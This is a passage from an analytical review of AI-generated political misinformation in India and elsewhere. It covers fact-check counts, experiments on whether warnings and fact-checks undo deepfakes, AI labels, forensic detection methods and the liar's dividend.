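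The most detailed figures come from Assam, where the Netherlands-based foundation DAHRD tracked AI content on Facebook and Instagram. According to Rizwan's summary of the study, at least 432 AI-generated posts appeared between November 2025 and early April 2026 and drew over 45 million views. Much of it attacked Gaurav Gogoi, the state's Congress leader, and some clips showed him reciting Pakistan's national anthem or standing beside its army chief. The foundation traced a network of 273 accounts through which content passed from pages linked to politicians to party pages, then to friendly media and finally to WhatsApp groups.

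A single Instagram account produced 102 of the 432 posts and 88% of the views. The other 330 posts had around five million views in total. One person can also watch a clip repeatedly, so the number of viewers may be smaller than the number of views. The study shows that AI propaganda reached a large audience in Assam, but it counted only AI posts, so it cannot show what share of the false content there was made with AI.

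Much of this propaganda is not presented as real. The BJP's Assam branch shared, and later deleted, an AI video of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at pictures of Muslim men. He defended it as symbolic. An earlier video from the same branch showed the state overrun by Muslims if the party lost power, and had around five million views before it was removed. A fact-checker can point out that neither scene happened, but few viewers would have thought they were real. Such videos may stir up hatred without adding to a count of false claims.

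The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) found at least 19 unlabelled AI-generated election videos between January and April. National rules requiring platforms to label synthetic content took effect on 20 February. The Quint's journalists searched by keyword, so 19 is a minimum, not an estimate of the total. Some of the videos only promoted parties' manifestos and welfare schemes. The number is evidence of poor compliance with the rules, and it doesn't measure the same thing as BOOM's 219.

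### Slovakia and Bangladesh

Even if AI accounts for a small share of false content, a single well-timed fake could still do harm. The usual example is an audio recording that appeared online two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was harder to rebut because it came out during the legal silence before polling, when politicians and the media had to stop campaigning. Šimečka's party finished second to Robert Fico's. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, since Fico's party was already a leading contender and no one measured how many voters heard the clip or believed it. But the case is good evidence that a fake can appear too late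 for an ordinary fact-check.

Bangladesh offers a better comparison of volume because its fact-checkers pooled their work. *2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026) combined the output of nine organisations, which debunked 1,185 different pieces of political misinformation between 11 December 2025 and 20 February 2026, around the election of 12 February. Of these, 528 concerned the election, according to Prothom Alo's *1,185 political disinformation cases in 72 days; 45pc linked to polls*, and AI had generated or altered about 12% of them, or around 63. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) counts 72 AI cases and calls the vote the country's first "AI-saturated election", which is hard to reconcile with a share of about 12%. Forty-seven of the 72 targeted the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won by a landslide,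 and the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) judged the election credible. Some of the fakes were still dangerous. After a gunman shot the activist Osman Hadi, an AI-made photograph showed a student leader having tea with the alleged attacker, which could lead people to blame the student leader for the shooting.

### Why a share of fact-checks is not a share of messages

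About one in five of the fact-checks BOOM published in 2025 (20.5%) concerned AI-made content. The AI-made share of false messages on Indian phones could be much lower or higher, because each fact-check counts once, however many people saw the falsehood. In a set of 100 fact-checks, 20 of them about AI, AI would account for 2.4% of views (20,000 of 820,000) if 1,000 people saw each AI item and 10,000 saw each of the others. If the audience sizes were reversed, it would account for 71% (200,000 of 280,000).

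Editors also choose what to check, and Logically Facts warns that its editorial criteria may affect how well its figures represent misinformation in general. A fake video of a prime minister is a more attractive subject than another old flood photograph, and an organisation that has just acquired detection software will probably look for chances to use it. But checkers may avoid AI material that they cannot prove is fake or that seems too silly to check. These habits change over time, so a rising share of AI content in fact-checks can reflect changes in what editors choose as well as in what people receive.

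The checks also lean towards public platforms. In just over half of BOOM's 258 election checks, a verified social media account had shared the claim. Fact-checkers see far less of what stays inside WhatsApp. AI slop tends to appear on platforms that pay for views, and WhatsApp doesn't pay for views in chats. The AI share may therefore be lower in private chats than in fact-checkers' archives, but much of what people forward on WhatsApp comes from those platforms, so the difference may be small.

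Even the number of AI cases is uncertain. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles from January 2025 to March 2026 in which the British fact-checker Full Fact raised the possibility of AI. Only 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved, and 13 more said it almost certainly was. The other 66 used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood. Counting only the unqualified cases would give less than a third of the total. BOOM's totals have no similar breakdown, so a small part of the rise in India may come from a greater readiness to suspect AI.

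The share of checks also does not measure harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed them. These judgements depend on a model of risk and on the evidence of audience reaction the researchers could find. But the same limitation applies to BOOM's figures, which count a picture of Messi at a pilgrimage and a false confession by a military leader equally.

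### What a new WhatsApp sample would need

Researchers could repeat the design of the Uttar Pradesh data collection. The team randomly chose the districts and ten villages in each, then recruited people until the sample matched the local mix of age, caste and religion. Their software collected messages from two months before to two months after each donation. It could also recognise cropped or re-encoded copies of an image or video, so researchers could see how many groups an item had reached.

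Some of the work would not require new volunteers. The collection runs to June 2024 and so covers the whole general election, but the fact-checker classified only the viral items from October to December 2023. Classifying a random sample from the campaign months, for falsehood and for AI, would give a proper baseline for the election. Liu and colleagues say privacy restrictions kept them from labelling every message, so the sample would have to be small, and the original consent would have to cover it.

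Measuring the current share of AI content would take a new round of data collection. Uttar Pradesh is due to elect its state assembly in early 2027, and sampling there before and during the campaign would allow a direct comparison with 2023 and 2024. The new round should also cover towns, at least one other state, and women, whom the earlier quotas did not aim to represent. Assam would be a sensible choice for the other state because the studies of Facebook and Instagram found a lot of AI material there.

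The researchers would also have to select messages differently. WhatsApp's label for highly forwarded items misses copies that people save and post again, so it would be better to sample items that appear in many groups, along with a random selection of ordinary messages. The sample should include voice notes. Coders should record separately whether an item is false and whether AI made it, so that AI greeting cards and miscaptioned real photographs aren't counted as false AI content. They should also have an "uncertain" category. A careful person could often spot an AI image by eye in 2023 but can do so much less often now, so any count would need forensic analysis and would still be a minimum.

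A sample of about 2,000 viral items would be enough for a first estimate of the AI share. If a fifth were false, as in the earlier sample, there would be 400 false items. An AI share of 20% among them would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so it would be easy to distinguish from the 5% that was plausible in 2024. The true margin would be wider because false items cluster in certain groups. The 401 that Liu and colleagues identified came from only 122 groups, so a few very active groups could skew the result. Researchers would need to spread the sample over many groups and report both the share of items made with AI and an estimate of how many members received them.

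If close to a fifth of the false items in such a sample were made with AI, BOOM's archive would be a reasonable guide to what circulates in private chats. If the share were nearer 5%, most of the rise since 2024 would have come from public platforms or from changes in what fact-checkers chose to check.

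## Whether a fact-check undoes a deepfake

AI-made clips make up a growing share of what Indian fact-checkers investigate, but nearly all the corrections in the experiments so far dealt with written or spoken claims. A video could be harder to correct because viewers feel they have seen the event themselves. Researchers have tested this by showing people synthetic videos or images with a warning, label or fact-check.

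A warning is a notice, shown before or alongside a piece of content, that the content is false or AI-made. A generic warning is a notice only that such content exists. A fact-check usually comes later. Most of the experiments measure belief or the reputation of the person in the video. A few measure what people say they would share, and none measures how many people a correction reaches.

### A fake confession

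*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) is the closest equivalent of the warehouse-fire experiment for video. In two of its three experiments, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official, then watched a 60-second clip in which he admitted taking a bribe. The clip appeared to have been filmed secretly in a bar. An actor had recorded the scene, and software had replaced his face with another actor's.

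Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes). A control group watched the scene with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Earlier deepfake studies had no such group, so they could show that a warning helped but not how much of the video's influence remained.

Experiment 1 had only two groups. The 100 people in the control group gave an average rating of −0.40, and the 75 who saw the deepfake after a specific warning that it was fake averaged 0.87. The video still had some influence despite the warning. Experiment 2 added people who saw the deepfake without a warning, which makes it possible to work out how much of that influence remained after a warning.

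| Experiment 2 | People | Average guilt rating | Called Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points, from −0.29 to 2.14. The specific warning lowered the rating by 1.52 points, to 0.62, which removed about 63% of the video's influence. By the measure in the last column, which draws on participants' own explanations, the warning removed only about half.

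These percentages are rough because each group had so few people. Within the margin of error, the remaining influence could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Even if the video's total effect were known exactly, the warning could have removed anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of it.

Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either kind of warning and agreed that it was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, still higher than the control group's, and 21 of them cited the video's content as their reason for thinking Carter guilty. This is the study's most striking result, but the 47 seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake, and people who thought it was only probably fake had some reason to remain suspicious of Carter.

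Few participants relied on the warning. Of the 28 people in the specific-warning group who thought the video was fake, 12 mentioned the warning and 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. Deepfakes have fewer visible defects now than in April 2023, when the experiment ran, so viewers warned today would have fewer visual clues that a video is fake.

The generic warning lowered the guilt rating nearly as much as the specific one, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also made them less sure of Carter's guilt when the video was genuine, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings.

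Experiment 3 used a different kind of accusation and newer technology. It showed 223 British participants a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing to eating meat. Generative AI had produced the video from three minutes of footage of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among viewers who saw no warning, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned. The experiment had no control group for whom the confession was inaudible, so it cannot show what share of the video's influence the warning removed.

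The main weakness, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, is that participants were judging a fictional person in a fictional fake. Some may have treated the video as the story's way of showing what Carter did, just as filmgoers consider a character guilty without believing the film is real. Nothing in participants' written explanations suggested this, but the researchers could not rule it out. If it happened often, the experiments exaggerate how much a deepfake influences people who know it is fake.

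### A fake witness

A larger study, which Clark and Lewandowsky helped to run, used a fake accusation instead of a fake confession. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that each recruited 1,250 British participants, about 250 per group. Participants read a briefing on a fictional hit-and-run that had badly injured a woman. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast guest who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. The control group read only the briefing.

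The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. In both experiments, the warning lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt, but people who saw it still thought him guiltier than the control group did. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, given the size of the groups.

In Experiment 1, half of the videos gave the witness a British accent and the other half an Indian one. British viewers found the Indian-accented version slightly more reliable, were less likely to think it was a deepfake, and gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings. Spearing and colleagues had expected them to trust the Indian accent less, based on earlier research on accents. They suggest that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. If that is right, a poor Hindi voice clone might fool fewer people in Lucknow than in Chennai,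 though nobody seems to have tested this. The warning was about equally effective with both accents.

Experiment 2 tested whether attacking the witness's character would help. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings, but the warning lowered them less for the socialite than for the doctor, probably because viewers already discounted what the socialite told them.

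Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the influence the doctor's video had without a warning. A warning alone presumably removed no more than that, so the 63% reduction in the much smaller bribery experiment is probably an overestimate.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the deepfake's influence remains because people dislike gaps in their account of an event. The briefing did not identify the driver, and only the deepfake implicated Whittaker, so viewers who rejected the accusation had no one left to blame. Fake admissions attributed to Indian military leaders during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan could work the same way, since most viewers had no other detailed account of the fighting.

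Fact-checkers could not safely copy the attack on the witness, because the person in a deepfake is usually its victim. Telling the public that a real woman is a publicity seeker after someone has cloned her face would harm her again. Spearing and colleagues say they wanted to understand how people process warnings and were not recommending the method.

### Two studies of politicians, with different answers

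Political deepfakes mostly target someone's reputation, and the two main studies of whether a fact-check repairs it disagree. One is *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues. They recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and surveyed them three times over a week, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026).

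Some participants watched a genuine political speech, and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Some read advice on spotting false news before watching. Others read a fact-check that refuted the false statements point by point immediately after watching.

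Most viewers were already sceptical of the deepfakes, yet they thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching them. The politicians' own supporters lowered their ratings most. The fact-check further reduced belief in the videos but did not restore viewers' opinions of either politician. The advice on false news had almost no effect. Most of the harm to the politicians' reputations had faded by the end of the week.

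Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran a study of 2,085 people using fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos worsened viewers' attitudes and emotions towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for that person. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

The studies most likely disagree because the damage came about in different ways. A fact-check can undo only damage that depends on believing the video. Dan's politician was fictitious, as *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) points out, so viewers had no earlier impression that could make the scandal seem out of character. Viewers who believed the video thought less of the politician, and had little reason to once they learned it was fake. Viewers of the Pelosi video mostly doubted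 it from the start, so lowering their belief further could do little for her. The damage may have come from the unpleasant experience of watching her defend a riot, much like the affective belief echoes that Thorson described.

The size of the damage may matter too. Dan reports substantial harm, whereas the harm to Pelosi and Buma was brief. If that harm was also small, a fact-check that removed half of it would be hard to distinguish from one that did nothing. Hameleers and colleagues used only one deepfake in each country, so their result may depend on those two clips, while Dan used several messages and three kinds of scandal.

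The bribery experiment does not fully fit this explanation. John Carter was also fictitious and the accusation was plausible, yet the deepfake still influenced people who accepted that it was fake. But a one-sentence warning gives no evidence, while a journalist's fact-check usually does. The questions also differed, because "is he guilty?" is about a fact and "would you vote for this politician?" is about an attitude.

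India has deepfakes of both kinds. The fakes of Modi apologising to Pakistan resemble the Pelosi video, because most viewers already have a firm opinion of him and would find the words strange. A fake bribery clip of a first-time village council candidate would be more like Dan's scandals. On this evidence, a fact-check should help the first-time candidate more than Modi, if voters see it.

Because the damage fades, timing also matters. A deepfake that harms a politician for a few days may do little lasting harm if it appears a month before the vote, even without a fact-check, but one that appears two days before, like the Slovak recording, could still affect voters at the polls. However, the participants in 2021 saw the fake only once or twice in a survey, and damage may last longer when new clips keep arriving.

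### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and plain text

Dan found that cheapfakes, made with ordinary editing, harmed the politician as much as deepfakes did. The same false stories in text alone did no such harm. If this holds in India, whether a fake is a video matters more than whether AI made it. In that case, the doctored clip of Amit Shah, made without AI, would have been as dangerous as a deepfake with the same message.

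Weikmann and colleagues compared techniques more directly by giving 802 Austrians four versions of an interview with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One was authentic, and another was the same footage with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The third, a cheapfake, added audio from her other interviews. In the fourth, a deepfake, an imitator spoke the false words and an app altered von der Leyen's lips to match.

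Viewers rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the authentic video on a seven-point scale, and less credible than the cheapfake or the miscaptioned footage. But belief that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees averaged 4.01 out of 7 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the cheapfake, compared with 3.47 after the authentic video. How credible people found the videos did not explain who came to hold the false belief. This is further evidence that a false video can influence people who doubt it.

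The deepfake was the only version that clearly damaged von der Leyen's reputation. Ratings of her integrity averaged 3.54 after the deepfake, 3.75 after the cheapfake, 3.85 after the miscaptioned footage and 4.06 after the authentic video. The difference between the deepfake and the cheapfake is small enough to be due to chance, so this result may not contradict Dan. Miscaptioned footage may do the least damage per viewer, but fact-checkers in India saw far more of it than of deepfakes in 2024, so its total effect could have been larger.

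Other researchers have found little difference between video and text. *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises two experiments with 5,750 Americans by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), who compared deepfakes of public officials with similar falsehoods in headlines and audio recordings. Up to half of the participants found the deepfakes credible, but they found the headlines and recordings just as credible and reacted to them about as emotionally. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate lowered people's willingness to vote for the politicians in them, but did not consistently do more harm than the same claims in text.

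The evidence therefore does not settle whether deepfakes deceive people more than text does, and Dan's is the main result suggesting that video does more damage. Belief and reputation may respond differently, since a headline can be as believable as a video but leave a weaker impression of the person it describes. But that does not explain the Irish result, which concerned votes.

Most of these experiments used fakes with noticeable flaws. The Pelosi and Buma videos had minor visual glitches and used voice actors. *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026), from Utah Valley University, reports that deepfakes changed voters' opinions as much as authentic videos did, and that Americans overwhelmingly failed to recognise them. Results from 2021 or 2023 may therefore understate how many people a deepfake deceives now. But if more of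 the damage now comes from people believing the video is real, a fact-check can undo more of it.

### Seeing the same deepfake again

A WhatsApp user may receive the same clip from several groups, and people tend to find claims more believable when they have heard them before. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a study of 8,070 people in the United States and seven Asian countries, not including India. Participants saw deepfakes that had already gone viral, including one of Kim Kardashian appearing to admit that she manipulated people online for money. Those who had seen a deepfake before the study were more likely to believe its claim. The link was stronger among people who got their news mainly from social media, and higher cognitive ability did not protect participants.

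The study did not randomly assign people to see the deepfakes beforehand, so the link is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. People who had come across the Kardashian clip may have followed accounts that spread such claims, or may already have been more inclined to believe them.

The 2021 experiment did control how often people watched. Seeing the Pelosi deepfake a second time damaged her reputation further among Americans but did not make the video more believable, Petrova reports. The two results are compatible if repetition makes a plausible claim more believable but an absurd one only more unpleasant. An Indian fact-check that replays a whole clip could therefore correct the false belief but further damage the target's reputation. A still image with a clear mark across it would be safer, although none of these studies tested one.

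### "AI-generated" labels and "false" labels

Platforms increasingly label synthetic content, and India's rules of February 2026 require them to. An "AI-generated" label describes how an image was made, while a "false" label is a judgement on what it shows. An AI image can illustrate a true story, and a real photograph can have a false caption.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had a small banner under the image.

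Every label lowered belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, the "false" label by 0.23 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. The gap between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance. The largest effect in either experiment, 0.34, came from a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading. About 63% of the people who saw no label believed the claim more than the average person who saw that one.

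The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on people's stated willingness to share a post in either experiment, while the "false" and "manipulated" labels reduced it. People share images for many reasons besides thinking them true, and they may still find an image funny after learning that it was AI-generated. On WhatsApp, where spread depends on users forwarding messages, a label that changes beliefs without changing sharing would do little to slow a false image.

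Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading AI images, so they could not measure how labels affect belief in other content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, where 1,354 participants judged true and false claims illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels again reduced belief in false claims with AI images. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, presumably because an image without a label seemed genuine. Participants were also less likely to believe true claims when the image had an AI label.

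The side effect on human-made images matters most in India, where BOOM's checks during the 2024 election covered far more old or unrelated footage than AI-made content. A genuine flood photograph from the wrong year would carry no AI label. If the missing label made the photograph seem more trustworthy, labelling AI content could help people recognise AI fakes but mislead them about old or unrelated footage, which is more common. A label based on a fact-check would avoid this problem for the items it covered, though unlabelled falsehoods might still gain some credibility.

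The evidence on labels comes from still images in surveys, and some of the American participants said they had not noticed the banner at first. On WhatsApp, a label would help a chat member only if it was part of the clip when someone downloaded and forwarded it. Cropping the clip or recording the screen could remove it.

### Warnings come before the clip and fact-checks come after

The studies by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues placed the warning immediately before the video, so viewers knew it was fake before they watched it. This is roughly what happens when a platform puts a notice over a post. In the studies of politicians, the fact-check came after the video. WhatsApp users nearly always see the fake first too, and the fact-check may arrive days later or not at all.

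The bribery experiment tested a warning, so its 63% figure is not an estimate of what a fact-check achieves. A warning lets people discount the video as they watch it. A fact-check has to change an impression that has already formed, but it can explain how checkers know the video is fake and what really happened. Earlier research on text found that later corrections are less effective. None of the deepfake experiments compared a specific warning with a fact-check of the same video.

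Combining a general warning with a specific correction may work better than either alone. Spearing and colleagues cite a study of a misleading AI-written article in which a warning that AI systems make mistakes did not help by itself but made a later correction more effective. Together, the two completely removed the article's influence. India's fact-checkers could remind followers of their WhatsApp Channels about voice clones before an election and then fact-check individual clips, though a general reminder might also make people doubt genuine recordings.

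Most participants in these experiments lived in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Austria. The Singapore team's study included Asian countries but did not test corrections. None of the experiments took place in India or inside a messaging app, where a clip comes from someone the viewer knows and others in the group may endorse it. The closest Indian evidence is the vigilantism experiment in Uttar Pradesh, but its participants listened to newsreaders and did not hear a cloned voice or see a victim appear to confess.

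### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question for India with one experiment of seven groups. One group would see no false clip. Three would see a Hindi deepfake of a local figure admitting to corruption, and three would see a real video miscaptioned to make the same accusation. Within each set of three, one group would get no correction, one a specific warning before the clip, and one a fact-check three days after it. Everyone would say how true they thought the accusation was, what they thought of the person, and whether they would forward the clip. They would answer the same questions again a week later and a month later.

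Participants should receive the clip and the fact-check on their own phones, in WhatsApp groups set up for the study. The person in the clip should be real, little known and willing to take part, which would avoid the problem of a fake about a fictional person. Using a famous politician would better test the result from Hameleers and colleagues, but it would be hard to justify sending thousands of Indian voters a convincing fake of a national leader. Even with a willing local figure, the researchers would have to tell participants at the end that the clip was fake and stop it from leaving the study groups.

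By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With groups of around 37, the bribery experiment could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Detecting a remaining influence of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the average that Walter and Tukachinsky found for ordinary falsehoods, would take 1,600 people in each of seven groups. That total of 11,200 is smaller than the 13,592 students in the Bihar lessons trial, but the real number would be higher because members of a chat influence one another and researchers would have to assign whole chats to each condition.

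If people who received the fact-check rated the local figure as highly as people who never saw the clip, the result would support Dan. If they rejected the accusation but still thought less of the person, it would support Hameleers and colleagues. If the miscaptioned video did as much lasting damage as the deepfake, AI would not be what makes these clips hard to correct.

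## How checkers prove a clip is fake, and what happens when real clips are denied

In the deepfake experiments, the researchers had made the fakes themselves, so they already knew which clips were real. But fact-checkers usually receive a clip with no record of where it came from, often after many people have forwarded it, and they have to trace its source before they can correct anything. They also have to show that a genuine recording is real when the person it embarrasses claims it was made with AI.

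Most of the evidence on these problems is about how accurately people and software judge clips, and how much people believe genuine ones. Little of it covers how often clips are shared or how many people they reach.

### The steps of a check

The original footage is usually the best proof that a clip is fake. Many Indian fakes are what Raina calls lip-sync deepfakes, which reuse real footage, so searching with still frames from the clip can lead to the original interview or speech. If the speaker's shirt, room and gestures are the same in both videos but the words are different, someone has altered one of them. If the older video is on an official channel, it is almost certainly the real one.

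Checkers also look for visual flaws, such as the blurred lips and altered teeth Raina mentions, and listen for abrupt cuts, odd stress on words and background noise that never changes.

Checkers next run detection programs, which are trained on real and synthetic examples and score how likely a file is to be AI-made. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit waits for three programs to agree before it consults specialists, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a tipline receives 100 clips, 20 of them fake, and each program catches 80% of fakes but also flags 10% of genuine clips. One program would flag 16 fakes and 8 genuine clips, so a third of its alarms would be false. If three programs made their mistakes independently, they would almost never all flag the same genuine clip, but they would all flag only about 10 of the 20 fakes. Real programs often share weaknesses, so requiring agreement prevents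 fewer false alarms than this example suggests.

Specialists can identify the traces behind a score. In one forensic summary, Dimplify reported with high confidence that AI had generated or altered a clip's audio. It attributed the voice to a conversion technique that makes one person's speech sound like another person's. It also noted synthetic background noise throughout and an audible jump cut at 13 seconds. A fact-checker can play a jump cut for readers to judge themselves.

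Checkers also contact the person shown and anyone else who was present. Their replies help most when they include something the checkers can verify, such as the full recording or proof that the person was elsewhere. A bare denial is weak evidence, because someone who really said the words in a clip has the same reason to deny it.

The unit opened its tipline in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the general election, and reviewed hundreds of different audio and video files in its first months. Its reports to users include any fact-checks by partner organisations, because showing that a voice is synthetic does not establish whether, for example, an advertised investment scheme exists.

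### What forwarding does to the evidence

WhatsApp compresses photos and videos sent in the ordinary way and strips out most of their metadata, the hidden record of when a file was made and with what device or software. Compression blurs the fine detail around the mouth that checkers most want to see. Someone who forwards a clip to a tipline is usually sending a copy of a copy. Sending it as a document preserves more detail and metadata, but only if everyone earlier in the chain did the same.

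Voice notes are even harder to check. They have no picture to search for, and a clip of a few seconds gives detection tools little speech to analyse. Raina reports that these tools struggle with AI speech mixed with background noise or music, so a forger can hide a cloned voice behind traffic or a song. Cloning has also become easy. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, cites the forensics expert Hany Farid, who said that one minute of recorded speech could be enough to make a convincing fake with a tool costing five dollars a month. A single speech posted online could therefore be enough to clone a village council candidate's voice.

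Different voice generators also need different detectors, according to *Synthetic audio detectors tested*, from DW Innovation at the German broadcaster DW. DW Innovation tried three free programs and concluded that journalists still lacked a dependable one. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, a Tech Policy Press review of real cases, describes audio as the most common and most challenging kind of manipulation.

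When a real video carries a cloned voice, a program that examines only the pictures may correctly find nothing wrong with them, so checkers have to test the sound separately. Images are similarly difficult to check when a forger uses AI to replace one small region, because almost all of the picture is genuine. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a picture of Ukrainian children in which a forger changed the signs they were holding to refer to the Azov military unit.

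Detection programs may also be less accurate on Bhojpuri or Tamil than on English. Several of the older collections of fakes that developers used to test these programs contained only English audio, according to *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). The Deepfakes Analysis Unit relies on its partners for translation and knowledge of regional rumours.

### How often people and programs are right

People are better at spotting fake political speeches in video than in text, at least when they know the speaker. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, showed 501 people 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with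 video and sound. They relied more on how the speaker sounded and looked than on what he said, so a text message quoting a politician gives readers very little basis for judging whether the quote is real.

In a second experiment, 302 participants recognised 83% of the fakes that used a voice actor but only 72% of those that used a synthetic copy of the president's voice.

These figures are probably too high for a WhatsApp user today. The synthetic voices date from 2023, the speakers were two of the most familiar people in the world, and the researchers had asked participants to look for fakes. People do worse with newer still images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises several studies in which people could often do no better than chance against the best AI-made pictures.

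Detection software has also performed poorly outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested programs on material that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. On a standard accuracy measure, open-source programs scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older test collections. Commercial programs did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts, which supports the unit's practice of sending difficult files to specialists.

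One cause is the training data. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) find in *The DeepSpeak Dataset* that common training collections still rely on low-quality, outdated deepfake generators. A program's advertised accuracy may therefore measure how well it catches fakes from several years ago.

### Showing the original or citing a tool

A cheapfake is often easier to disprove convincingly than an AI-generated clip. When BOOM checked the doctored clip of Amit Shah, it could point to the complete speech from Telangana. A reader who distrusts BOOM can play both versions and hear what was cut. If a checker relies on AI-detection software instead, the reader has to trust an unfamiliar program, and can fairly object that such programs make mistakes.

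None of the experiments described so far directly compares these two kinds of proof. The nearest evidence is from Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with a bribery video. Viewers who recognised the fake mentioned something they had seen in it more often than the warning they had read. That fits the idea that evidence people can inspect convinces them more, but the comparison is loose because the researchers did not show anyone an original.

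Checkers can show that a deepfake built on real footage is fake if they find the source. The clips of Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh used genuine video with cloned voices, so comparing them with the originals would show the change without a detection score. For a voice note with no known source, fact-checkers have to combine weaker evidence, such as a specialist's account of particular flaws and the speaker's whereabouts at the time. They should also say how sure they are, because an overconfident verdict that turns out to be wrong would give people a good reason to dismiss the next one.

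### Calling a genuine speech a deepfake

Because convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested part of this idea with 788 Dutch adults. They all watched a real video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Commission politician, promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate plan.

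Some participants then read an invented fact-check calling the video a deepfake that the climate lobby had manipulated. Others read one saying only that the video contained inaccurate claims. The rest read nothing at that stage, but some saw one of the false fact-checks three days later. Participants rated the video's credibility and their support for the Green Deal in both sessions.

In the main results, both accusations made the genuine video less credible by similar amounts, even though people found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one. The effect was still there after three days, and an accusation that arrived three days late also lowered the video's credibility. In a pilot with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 for credibility with no accusation, 3.84 after the milder accusation and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation.

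The drop was larger among people who considered climate change urgent, even though they might have been expected to defend the speech. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that these people cared more about accuracy and so took an apparent correction more seriously. If so, a forged fact-check could do the most harm among people who normally trust fact-checks. In India, a forger could make one in minutes with a copied logo and post it to the same groups as the genuine clip.

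The size of the effect is uncertain. Three of the five groups had seen no accusation in the first session, yet one of them rated the video significantly lower than another. Such differences arise by chance or from who is in each group, and they make it harder to say how much the accusation affected ratings.

The experiment is good evidence that a false accusation can reduce belief in a real video, but weak evidence of a dividend for the person in it. The accusation came from an unnamed fact-checker, whereas usually the speaker makes it to escape blame. The experiment did not measure whether the accusation improved anyone's opinion of a politician caught on tape, and support for the Green Deal did not change.

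### Doubt without an accusation

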